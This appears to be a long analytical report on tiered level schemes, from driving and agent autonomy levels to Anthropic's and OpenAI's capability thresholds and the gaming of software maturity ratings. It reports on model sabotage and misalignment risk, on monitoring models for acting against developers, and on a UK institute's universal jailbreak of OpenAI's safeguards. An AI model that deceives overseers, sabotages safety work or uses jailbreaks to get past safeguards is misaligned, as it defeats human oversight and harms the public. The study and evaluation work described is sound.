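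The board proposed examining each design from three angles instead of assigning it a level. The first is who uses the automation, from the operator of one vehicle to the commander of a whole mission. The second is how the division of work changes during the mission. The third is what trade-offs the design makes, such as handling the unexpected less well in order to be more efficient in normal conditions. A designer learns more from this than from a number, but cannot use it to compare two systems quickly. The board based its advice on a review of studies and its own observations of military programmes. It did not compare programmes that used levels with programmes that did not.

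Some airlines reached a similar conclusion from experience. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a US aviation working group which found that several airlines first had pilots follow rigidly defined levels of automation. Pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off separately, and many combinations have no natural order. Several of these airlines dropped the fixed levels and let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

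Shipping organisations still use levels but have tried to allow for the problem. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) lists several competing schemes, each with four to six levels. Under the scheme of the International Maritime Organization, which regulates world shipping, a ship may operate at more than one degree of autonomy during a voyage. A British code adds that different functions on the same ship may be at different levels.

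The maritime organisation's degrees also depend on where the crew is, not only on how autonomous the ship is. The second degree is a remotely controlled ship with a crew on board, and the third is a remotely controlled ship without one. Sending the crew ashore therefore raises the ship's degree, even if its computers do exactly what they did before. The distinction is still useful for safety rules, because a ship without a crew has nobody on board to put out a fire.

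### The SAE levels of driving automation

The public knows the levels for cars best. They come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, which the engineering standards body first published in 2014. The levels apply to individual features rather than whole cars, so one car can have a Level 2 feature for city streets and a Level 3 feature for motorways.

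| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road | Takes over if the feature cannot cope | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | driver | driver | driver | – |
| 1 | feature does one, driver the other | driver | driver | limited conditions |
| 2 | feature | driver | driver | limited conditions |
| 3 | feature | feature | person, when asked | limited conditions |
| 4 | feature | feature | feature | limited conditions |
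| 5 | feature | feature | feature | wherever a person could drive |

From top to bottom, the levels in the table form a perfect Guttman scale, because at each level the feature keeps every duty it took over at the level below. The levels are ordered by the feature's responsibility, and this order is true by definition, so it doesn't depend on evidence about real cars.

Suppose dirt covers a car's sensor while it is driving on a motorway. With a Level 2 feature, the driver should already be watching and must react at once. A Level 3 feature has to detect the problem and alert the person to take over, and a Level 4 feature has to bring the car to safety even if the person is asleep. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) describes a clearer line between Levels 3 and 4 as the main change in that year's revision, which SAE made jointly with the International Organization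 for Standardization. The revision also defined terms for remote support, in which a person elsewhere helps a driverless car.

The maker assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, without a driving test. A prototype meant to drive without human help is at Level 4 even if it drives badly and an engineer sits behind the wheel to correct its mistakes. A maker can also declare a feature Level 2, which leaves the driver responsible.

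Among products on sale in 2025, a higher level meant more responsibility for the system but not always more ability. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 feature, could steer through city streets, junctions and motorways across the United States, as long as the driver kept watching. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, at Level 3, let its user look away from the road, but in Germany it worked only on motorways, at up to 95 kilometres an hour. Waymo's driverless taxis, at Level 4, could carry passengers only within mapped areas of certain cities. On a capability test such as turning left at a city junction, the Level 2 feature would pass and the Level 3 feature would fail.

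This is not a fault in the standard. A company that lets its customers look away has good reason to restrict where the feature works, because it has to be confident that the feature will handle nearly everything it meets. If customers must watch the road, the company can release a feature that works on more kinds of road but makes more mistakes. But the numbering encourages buyers to assume, wrongly, that a Level 3 feature simply drives better than a Level 2 feature.

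Even official publications misapply the levels. The National Academies' summary gives automatic emergency braking as an example of Level 1 assistance, but the standard excludes such systems from its levels because they intervene only for a moment and do not take over any of the driving. SAE International tried to correct what it called "frequently misunderstood concepts" in a 2021 revision, seven years after the first edition.

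Level 2 also gives drivers a task that the lumberjack experiments suggest people do badly. They have to stay ready for a rare mistake while the feature chooses and carries out nearly every action. The evidence from cars is less clear. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) described the findings that preceded its own meta-analysis as mixed. Some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road, and some found the same mental workload as in ordinary driving.

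The best argument for the SAE levels is that they gave engineers, lawyers and regulators a common language. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), written for the standard's tenth anniversary, describes how the standard began by settling technical terms and later focused more on the roles of the people involved. The US road safety agency adopted the levels as its own categories. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not use them. Its test is whether a car can travel safely and legally without a person watching it, an ability that the SAE levels do not measure.

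### Levels for AI agents

AI agents are systems that use tools like a web browser or a command line to carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and testing a program. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. It treats autonomy as a decision that designers make, separate from what the agent can do. A very capable agent can have a low level of autonomy if its designers make it ask permission for everything.

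Their scheme is easy to confuse with the autonomy levels in "Levels of AGI" by Morris and colleagues, which are named after the AI system's role.

| Level | Role of the AI system (Morris and colleagues) | Role of the user (Feng and colleagues) | What the user does (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tool | operator | directs every action |
| 2 | consultant | collaborator | plans and works alongside the agent |
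| 3 | collaborator | consultant | gives advice and preferences when the agent asks |
| 4 | expert | approver | steps in after failures or approves risky actions |
| 5 | agent | observer | watches, and can press an emergency stop |

Both lists include "consultant" and "collaborator", but in opposite orders. OpenAI's web-browsing agent, which was called Operator, is an example of level 2 in the second scheme, where "operator" is the human's role at level 1.

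Two papers that adopt Feng and colleagues' five user roles describe level 4 differently. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a level 4 agent asks its user for approval in specified risky situations. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), it turns to its user when it meets an obstacle it cannot get past by itself. If a coding agent is about to delete a company's database and nothing is blocking it, it should probably ask under the first description but could go ahead under the second. Feng and colleagues' own definition covers both cases, and each paper kept only part of it.

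Researchers also disagree about whether level 5 agents exist yet. *Defining AI Agents* reports that fully autonomous agents are not in operation, although classifications include them. Feng and colleagues put two existing systems at level 5: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which carries out machine-learning research. Both can work through a task without a user. Whether that makes them "fully" autonomous depends on how wide a range of situations an agent must be able to handle to qualify.

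Voyager also shows why autonomy should not be treated as a measure of danger. It needs no supervision, but the worst it can do is play badly. An agent at level 4 that can pay a company's bills could do much more harm, even if a person approves the larger payments. The TrustX framework uses autonomy in sorting agents by risk and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. That is reasonable for agents with the same powers and task, but comparing agents in different jobs also requires information about what each can affect.

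Separate dimensions can supply some of that information. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades agents on autonomy, efficacy (their power to affect their surroundings), goal complexity, and generality (the range of tasks they can handle). In the resulting profiles, Voyager would have high autonomy and low generality, while a chatbot that answers questions on any subject but takes no actions would have roughly the reverse. Profiles show differences that a single number would hide, but as with Parasuraman's four stages, a regulator who needs a single ranking still has to decide which dimension counts for more.

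*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of authority that a person can hand over, but combines them into one scale of five levels, each matched to a range on Sheridan and Verplank's list. A single scale works only if developers hand over the four kinds in much the same order. A team that let an agent release software without asking, but not choose what to build, might not fit any level.

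### What remains untested

The schemes for agents rest mainly on argument and examples, and are supported by far fewer experiments than the levels of automation. They are meant to help people think about design and regulation, and a clear description may be enough for that. Stronger claims need evidence that assessors assign the same level to the same agent and that people supervise agents differently at different levels.

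An agent's level of autonomy in use may also differ from the level it was designed for. Feng and colleagues ask how designers of level 4 agents can prevent "meaningless approvals". A user who approves every request without reading it has become an observer, so two users of the same product may be at different levels.

Records of actual use can show how often this happens. In early 2026 Anthropic published figures on how people supervised its coding agent, Claude Code. Experienced users were more likely than beginners to let the agent act without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often. This suggests that many had switched from checking each action in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when something looked wrong. A count of approvals alone would have suggested that they had handed over control. Such records cannot show whether users stepped in at the right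 moments. People who write software may also supervise an agent more skilfully than people who use one to book travel.

The automation experiments offer a way to find out. Researchers could give the same agent and tasks to groups of users in each of the five roles, and plant a serious mistake late in the work. They would record how much each group got done before the mistake, how many people caught it and how long they took to fix it. They would need to test professionals as well as students, because the gap between the two has kept the argument over control rooms going. They should also repeat the trial with a weaker and a stronger agent. The length of task an agent can complete alone is separate from how closely somebody watches it, and supervision that is safe with an agent that fails every hour may not be safe with one that fails once a month.

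## How Anthropic and OpenAI have applied their thresholds

AI companies have to assign a level whenever they release a new model, even if no one has run the right experiment. Anthropic and OpenAI have published details of these decisions. When the evidence was unclear, they sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold because they could not rule it out. In other cases they had only weak evidence and concluded that the model had not crossed it.

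### From fixed tests to a burden of proof

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, relied on tests chosen in advance and a sixfold safety margin. The company dropped both in October 2024, according to its changelog. It had concluded that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be stricter than necessary, and that the science of testing was too immature to determine how wide the margin should be. From then on, staff had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold.

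The new rule put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted weaker safeguards, so Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having found that the model needed it. The rule also became harder to satisfy as models improved, because a test that a model passes easily cannot show the limits of the model's ability.

### The survey of 16 employees

In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for automated research covered models that could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to judge whether the model had reached the threshold.

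METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey in detail. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven people chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Three others thought replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

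Anthropic messaged those five people directly to clarify their answers. It then reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's more accurate summary was that the other 15 put the chance below 50 per cent. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood in April and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections.

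Even the corrected result is weak evidence. Suppose all 16 employees had thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the model could replace a researcher. They would all have chosen the lowest answer, and the survey would have made them all seem confident that the model was below the threshold. METR suggested adding an answer such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

The survey may also have steered people towards reassuring answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, its opening line said that the results would help rule that level in or out, and the table with the key question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more danger, so nobody would have found out if one of the other 11 had misunderstood the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it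 had read only summaries of the conversations.

METR also had doubts about the question itself, because AI could speed up research enormously without replacing anyone completely, for example by running every experiment while people chose the direction. Anthropic also used AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons development, without arguing explicitly that AI research would be automated first.

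METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this judgment largely on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic may therefore have reached the right conclusion on inadequate evidence, since it could not have used the evidence from public use when deciding whether to release the model.

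Anthropic seems to have set a lighter burden of proof for Opus 4.6 than for Opus 4 in 2025. It applied the stronger safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. For Opus 4.6, five of 16 employees initially gave answers that would have put the model at or near the research threshold, and Anthropic questioned them further. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, which covered some of the same issues.

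### What version 3.0 put in place of levels

Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0. In the announcement, it explained that it had hoped the thresholds would push its own staff to build safeguards, encourage other companies to adopt similar policies, and persuade outsiders that a danger had arrived. It thought the thresholds had largely achieved the first two aims but had mostly failed at the third because of what it called a "zone of ambiguity", in which models had come close to a threshold but nobody could say whether they had passed it. Anthropic could add safeguards on such evidence, but it could not make a strong case that governments and other companies should act too.

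Anthropic also made the change because it thought higher levels might be impossible to meet without collective action, although it had put ASL-3 protections in place alone and at a reasonable cost. It cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

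| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for more capable models | higher ASLs, which Anthropic largely left undefined | a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, recommended for the whole industry |
| If safeguards are not ready | an implied promise to pause | a promise to delay only in certain cases, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Account to the public | reports on particular models | a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models and some internal ones |

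A strong argument has to address a particular danger, but the developer chooses how to make it. For non-novel chemical and biological weapons, a developer would argue that using its products or stealing its model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that people may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. The change makes the rules more flexible but probably reduces interrater agreement. Two inspectors can easily agree on whether each control on a required list is present, but they may disagree about whether an argument is strong.

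The policy's appendix uses ASLs only as names for existing protections, so there is no longer an ASL-4 above ASL-3. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards.

The Risk Reports soon brought back ordered categories in another form by rating each danger in words. The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and divides its case on misalignment, the danger of models acting against human intentions, into eight claims. It calls some kinds of misalignment "somewhat unlikely" and others "very unlikely". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, reports that Anthropic had raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", wording that shows the direction of the change but not its size.

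The same post reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. Anthropic therefore changed its past rating for non-novel weapons to a worse one. Anyone relying on the name "ASL-3" during those months would have overestimated the protection.

### The thresholds in late 2026

Anthropic has two biology thresholds, a lower one for non-novel weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

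The higher threshold had changed in May. In February it had covered models that could "significantly help" a team make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new wording makes the threshold harder to cross by requiring that a model be able to stand in for a scarce world-leading specialist, but easier by requiring only damage comparable to that of COVID-19. A verdict of "not crossed" in November therefore does not mean quite the same thing as it would have in February.

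The new wording is also more precise. It specifies a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and the baseline is what that team could have done with only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed date matters because AI improves in small steps. If testers compared each model with its predecessor, they might never find a significant increase in danger, even if the total increase over several years was very large.

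Anthropic has had more trouble wording its threshold for automated research.

| Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | significantly advancing AI development |
| March 2025 | two thresholds: automating entry-level research work, and dramatically speeding up AI scaling |
| February 2026 | achieving two years of 2018–2024 progress in one |
| April 2026 | a clarified version of the February wording |
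| July 2026 | replacing all the company's researchers, or doubling the pace of progress in a way likely to lead to further acceleration |

The July revision addressed the case where AI makes research much faster but other factors slow it down. Suppose AI normally improves ninefold a year, but would improve only threefold without AI systems doing some of the research. If their help keeps the improvement at ninefold, one year brings as much progress as two years would without it, since 3 × 3 = 9. Anthropic would still not consider the threshold crossed, because overall progress has not accelerated. It reasons that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady trend may simply continue. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

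Outside reviewers have reached different conclusions about the overall risk and about the thresholds. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

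METR had access to much more of Anthropic's private data for its November review of the section on automated research. It accepted the low risk rating but not the claim that the models were clearly below the early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because risk also depends on safeguards and on how people use a model. An outside reviewer's agreement that a model is safe enough therefore does not confirm that the company assigned the right level.

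### How GPT-5.3-Codex became High

OpenAI faced a similar decision in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, although the company acknowledges in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required attackers to find advanced flaws, carry out an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to expand the attack or avoid detection. It chose a test for each of these three skills. Failing any test could keep a model below High, but passing all three did not prove that the model was High.

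| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | professional-level hacking challenges | about the same | about the same |
| Consistency | attacking real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Complete attacks | 15 simulated network scenarios | 53% | 80% |

OpenAI kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the model was not consistent enough. If OpenAI based this decision on the web application test, the threshold lay between 87 and 90 per cent. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the models with those two scores differed by about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance.

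The rise from 8 to 12 network scenarios is better evidence of a real improvement. But the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had solved nine, one more than GPT-5.2-Codex, so scores have not risen with every release.

The security company Irregular found that GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not rated High, did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on all three of the company's main types of challenge. On simulated network attacks, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 100 per cent and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 86 per cent. Irregular ran the two models in different software, so the comparison is not exact. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every challenge in a separate set of multi-stage attacks.

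The simulated networks lacked active defenders who might have noticed and stopped the model, so even a perfect score would have left doubt about whether it could attack a well-defended target. OpenAI decided that it could no longer rule out High and added the safeguards.

### The complaint under California's SB 53

The High rating led to a legal dispute within days. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore violating SB 53, the California law that took effect in January 2026. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance, as Nolan explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026).

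The Midas Project argued that a High rating in cybersecurity required safeguards against the model itself, such as measures to stop it from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded in the system card that its framework was ambiguous and could be read as requiring the safeguards for any internal use of a High model.

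The two interpretations lead to different results only for a model that is High in cybersecurity but lacks long-range autonomy. OpenAI put GPT-5.3-Codex in this category, so its decision was defensible only if it was right about both the rule's meaning and the model's autonomy.

Critics disputed both claims. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

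OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on the judgment of its own experts. It also monitored internal use of its models for five months and saw signs that GPT-5.3-Codex was unlikely to act against its developers. But those signs are evidence about how the model tends to behave, and a model can have an ability without using it.

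OpenAI treated the model as having High cyber capability because it could not rule this out, but it treated the model as lacking autonomy even though it could not test autonomy robustly. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, the extra safeguards would have applied even under its own interpretation of the rule.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked in February. OpenAI promised to make its meaning explicit in future versions of the framework. It has since rated GPT-5.6 Sol High and GPT-6 Astra Critical.

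### Kasirzadeh's critique

Kasirzadeh (2024) had anticipated several of these problems in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*. She analysed Anthropic's original policy as a measurement model, which links a construct, in this case catastrophic risk, to things people can observe. These included test scores, the conditions in which people would use an AI model, and the results of red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model do something dangerous. The ASL rated the risk on an ordinal scale, and its success would depend on its validity and reliability.

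One of Kasirzadeh's objections was that Anthropic's policy did not clearly define ASL-4 and above. Unlike biosafety levels, which stop at 4, ASLs could continue indefinitely. She warned that this could falsely reassure people that safeguards would always keep up with AI's abilities, and let companies postpone hard measures to some unspecified time. As models approached the higher levels, Anthropic concluded that it might be unable to meet the requirements alone and dropped those levels, which supports her warning.

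Kasirzadeh also questioned how Anthropic defined a catastrophe. The original policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. She asked why the threshold should not be 10,000 or 100,000 deaths, and who had the authority to choose. Anthropic has since removed the numbers instead of justifying them. Its policy now uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, while SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. An accident that killed a thousand people would count under the law but might not under the policy.

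Another objection was that the policy considered only harm caused directly by a single model. Criminals might combine several models that are each safe alone, or AI might contribute to a disaster indirectly. Anthropic has partly answered this objection, because its threshold for misaligned systems now covers sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely and takes into account how much people rely on the system. But testers still mostly assess models one at a time.

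Kasirzadeh also objects that a model can pass red-teaming because the testers were less inventive than a future attacker. She wanted developers held responsible for placing a dangerous model at too low a level, perhaps through financial obligations tied to the accuracy of their ratings. SB 53 only partly does this, because it penalises a company for violating its framework, and a company could follow its framework carefully and still get the rating wrong.

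Her description of ASLs as a risk scale fits the 2023 policy better than later ones. Once Anthropic used ASLs only to describe safeguards, her questions about validity and reliability applied mainly to the capability thresholds. She did not propose abolishing levels. She recommended stricter precautions for higher levels, with wider safety margins, the burden of proof on the developer, and release in stages. The best defence of what the companies did is similar to this advice.

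### Thresholds as triggers

A capability threshold could prompt a company to add safeguards in time even if nobody can say exactly how dangerous the model is. A smoke alarm is worth having for a similar reason. It doesn't measure the size of a fire, and burnt toast sometimes sets it off, but a false alarm does little harm and an undetected fire can kill.

This defence works when uncertainty about the risk does not change the decision. Suppose a dangerous model would cause an average of $10 billion in harm, and safeguards costing $50 million would prevent half of it. The safeguards are worth buying if the chance that the model is dangerous, multiplied by $5 billion, is greater than $50 million, which is true of any chance above 1 per cent. A company that cannot tell whether the chance is 10 or 60 per cent does not need to find out, because it should buy the safeguards either way.

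Now suppose the only adequate response is a long delay that costs $2 billion. The delay is worthwhile only if the chance is above 40 per cent, so the decision depends on whether the chance is 10 or 60 per cent. Imprecise thresholds can therefore work well for cheap safeguards but badly for expensive ones.

Anthropic and OpenAI both acted on uncertain evidence when they had affordable protections ready, but Anthropic abandoned fixed requirements for the higher levels when it expected them to be extremely costly. If a model crosses its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic now commits to relatively little beyond what it already does. It would apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, study the most worrying routes to such weapons and advise policymakers. Its recommendation for the whole industry is more demanding and would probably include protection against well-resourced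 attackers.

The companies' accounts suggest that the triggers led to better protection. Anthropic says the ASL-3 requirements pushed it to develop more accurate classifiers. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with a system that monitors conversations about hacking, and the company required frequent users of the riskiest functions to verify their identity. Some of this might have happened without a threshold, since a company would suffer badly if its model helped to cause a disaster.

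The UK AI Security Institute spent about ten hours developing a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past OpenAI's safeguards on many different requests. It worked on 78 per cent of a set of forbidden cybersecurity requests, with up to 200 attempts per request. OpenAI's own testers found six complete universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours. The company accepted the remaining risk because such methods are hard to discover and it could still detect and ban people who used them.

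A threshold is also less useful once models have crossed it. OpenAI has treated successive GPT-5 models as High in biology and applied the same safeguards each time, so the rating no longer changes what the company does. It then needs a higher threshold, where safeguards are usually more expensive and measurement errors matter more.

To work as a trigger, a threshold also needs a rule for unclear evidence, and the company has to set that rule before it sees the results. Otherwise, it can be more cautious about one threshold than another. For example, Anthropic could have decided in advance to treat the research threshold as crossed if more than one employee in ten thought a model was likely to meet it. In the survey on Opus 4.6, five in 16 initially thought so.

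Even when a trigger is well designed, only the company that set it may find it convincing. Anthropic can add safeguards because it is unsure about a model, but a government that wants to impose requirements on every developer will usually need stronger evidence of danger. Better measurement is therefore important for collective action, even where an individual company can manage without it.

### What the published record leaves out

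Almost all of this evidence comes from documents the companies chose to publish or from reviewers they gave access to. OpenAI released only a summary of its internal report on the GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards, partly because the details could help attackers. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic withheld examples that made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

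Anthropic also had the right to veto METR's reviews of the Opus 4.6 reports and METR's October review. It vetoed none of them, and METR did not change its October conclusions after Anthropic read the draft. The terms were better for the November review because, although Anthropic could remove private information, METR could disclose the removals.

Outside review remains mostly voluntary. Anthropic's policy requires it only when a report covers an exceptionally capable model and the public version omits important information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can also request a review, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. That report includes Claude's review of its misalignment argument, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and so not an independent reviewer. Williams and Freund welcomed the Risk Reports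 as a step forward but thought Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework".

The record may also make the more open company look worse. People know about the flaws in the Opus 4.6 survey because Anthropic published the initial answers and gave METR the questions. If Anthropic had published only its conclusion that the model was below the threshold, it would have looked more certain and attracted less criticism. The number of known mistakes is therefore a poor guide to which company applies its thresholds more carefully.

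## How incentives change the level that is assigned

A level becomes harder to trust once money depends on it. If crossing a threshold wins a contract or triggers expensive safeguards, people have a reason to influence which side they land on, and doing so is often easier than changing the property the threshold is supposed to mark. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who warned in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them for control.

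The temptation to game an assessment is greatest near a threshold. A supplier that nearly qualifies for level 3 can win contracts with a little extra effort, while one far below cannot and one well above doesn't need to. If gaming is heavy, there should therefore be more cases than expected just on the profitable side of the threshold.

### Four routes across a line

| Route | When a high level pays | When a low level pays |
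|---|---|---|
| Change the system | a supplier adopts the practices that assessors look for | a developer trains a model with slightly less computation than a legal limit |
| Change the test effort | a supplier coaches its staff before interviews | a developer stops testing once a model has failed |
| Change the rule | a manager gets permission to use an immature technology | a developer narrows what a safety standard covers |
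| Choose the label | a supplier applies one division's rating to the whole company | a carmaker declares a feature Level 2, so the driver stays responsible |

Tiered schemes are often meant to make developers change their systems. If a developer removes virology papers from a model's training data to keep it below a weapons threshold, and the model becomes less useful to attackers, the threshold has worked. The developer is gaming the scheme only if the change lowers the model's score without making the model less dangerous.

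Suppliers under the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) wanted high levels, whereas AI developers usually save money and time if their models get low ones. Errors in CMM levels therefore tend to be too high, and errors in AI levels too low. Careless testing tends to hurt a supplier that wants a good rating, but it helps a developer that wants a model to stay below a threshold.

### Cramming for the Capability Maturity Model

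In *A critical look at software capability evaluations*, Bollinger and McGowan (1991) concluded that the method the US Department of Defense used to rank software suppliers was so flawed that the department should abandon it rather than repair it. Humphrey and Curtis (1991) replied that their institute, which ran the scheme, told auditors not to base contract recommendations on maturity grades.

That defence depended on what buyers did with the results. *Reuse of Software Capability Evaluations in Source Selection*, a later defence policy paper, describes contract boards using the findings to judge each bidder's risk. *Bursting the CMM Hype* (Koch, 2004), an investigation for a magazine read by heads of computing departments, reported that by 2004 many government agencies required at least level 3.

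The early evaluations relied on the 1987 questionnaire. Bollinger and McGowan (2009), in an update to their critique, called its 85 answers "astonishingly sparse" data for a label that could bar a company from bidding. A former manager at the defence contractor Westinghouse told Koch that it had been easy to cram for the questionnaire. The high internal consistency of the answers did not protect against cramming, because someone who has learned the right answers gives them consistently.

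From 1991, trained appraisers visited companies to check what they really did, which made cheating harder but put pressure on the appraisers. One appraiser told Koch that an executive had asked her, "How much for a Level 2?" She thought the company was at level 1 and walked out. Her colleague stayed, and the company got its rating. Another appraiser discovered that managers had coached all the developers he was due to interview. He thought the company would have earned its level anyway.

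Companies also claimed more than their appraisals supported. Appraisers usually examined 10 to 30 per cent of a company's projects, but every service company Koch interviewed applied the result to the whole business. One supplier that had never been assessed told a Chicago client it was at level 4.

These accounts show that gaming happened, but not how often. The institute acknowledged only one recent case of an appraiser losing a licence for an improper rating, and it did not monitor what companies claimed. Defence officials saw a wider problem. *Improving the Integrity of the CMMI Product Suite* (Schaeffer, Osiecki and colleagues, 2007) reported that suppliers were working at lower levels than they had achieved in formal appraisals. Some may have cheated, while others may have changed since their appraisal but kept the rating, which lasted for life, or failed to use their standard process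 on new projects.

### What a high level was worth

Indian software exporters had a strong reason to seek a high level, because foreign clients could not easily judge their work. According to *To CMM or Not to CMM?* (Gao and Gopal, 2007), 50 of the world's 70 level 5 companies were in India. The paper followed 66 Indian companies from 1997 to 2002 and found that exports rose and costs fell after certification. The later journal article on the same industry and years, *Certification in the Indian Offshore IT Services Industry*, also found a rise in exports but no significant improvement in costs.

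The journal article concludes that certification worked mainly as a signal to customers. More cost-effective companies were more likely to seek certification, so clients could learn something accurate about a company from its label, even if earning it changed little inside the company. But the signal loses value as more companies become certified. *Contingent Effects of Quality Signaling* (Gao, Gopal and Agarwal, 2010) found that certification raised a company's exports more when fewer of its competitors had it.

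Koch also cites a survey in which Reasoning, a company that inspected software automatically, checked 89 programs. On average, companies that claimed a CMM level had as many defects in their code as companies that did not, and those claiming level 5 had the most. But after Reasoning sent the code back for repair, only the companies that claimed a level improved their code. The companies reported their own levels, so false claims could have hidden a real difference in the first inspection.

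### Waivers and self-declared readiness

Managers using technology readiness levels (TRLs) have an alternative to inflating a rating, because a project can sometimes go ahead without the required level. When a technology misses its target at a review, they can cancel the project, wait, or issue a waiver that accepts the risk. At BP, 15 people must sign the waiver, including engineers, independent verifiers and vice presidents. Olechowski and colleagues found no formal waiver procedure at the other six organisations they studied, although the Department of Defense's guidance lets the official in charge of the review decide.

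A waiver lets a project proceed with a technology below the required technology readiness level (TRL) without changing the technology's rating. The record still shows that the technology was immature, so auditors can later check whether it caused trouble. An inflated rating removes that evidence. Making waivers very hard to get could therefore backfire, since a manager who needs 15 signatures to admit that a technology is at TRL 5 may be tempted to find a reason to rate it TRL 6.

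Managers don't always give in to that temptation. GAO found that in two US nuclear weapons programmes, most of the technologies tracked by the cost office had not reached the required level when development began. The programmes went ahead with the low ratings still on record. Officials can also make a rule stricter. Inside Defense reported that the US Missile Defense Agency had raised the level it required of two competing interceptor designs from TRL 5 to TRL 6.

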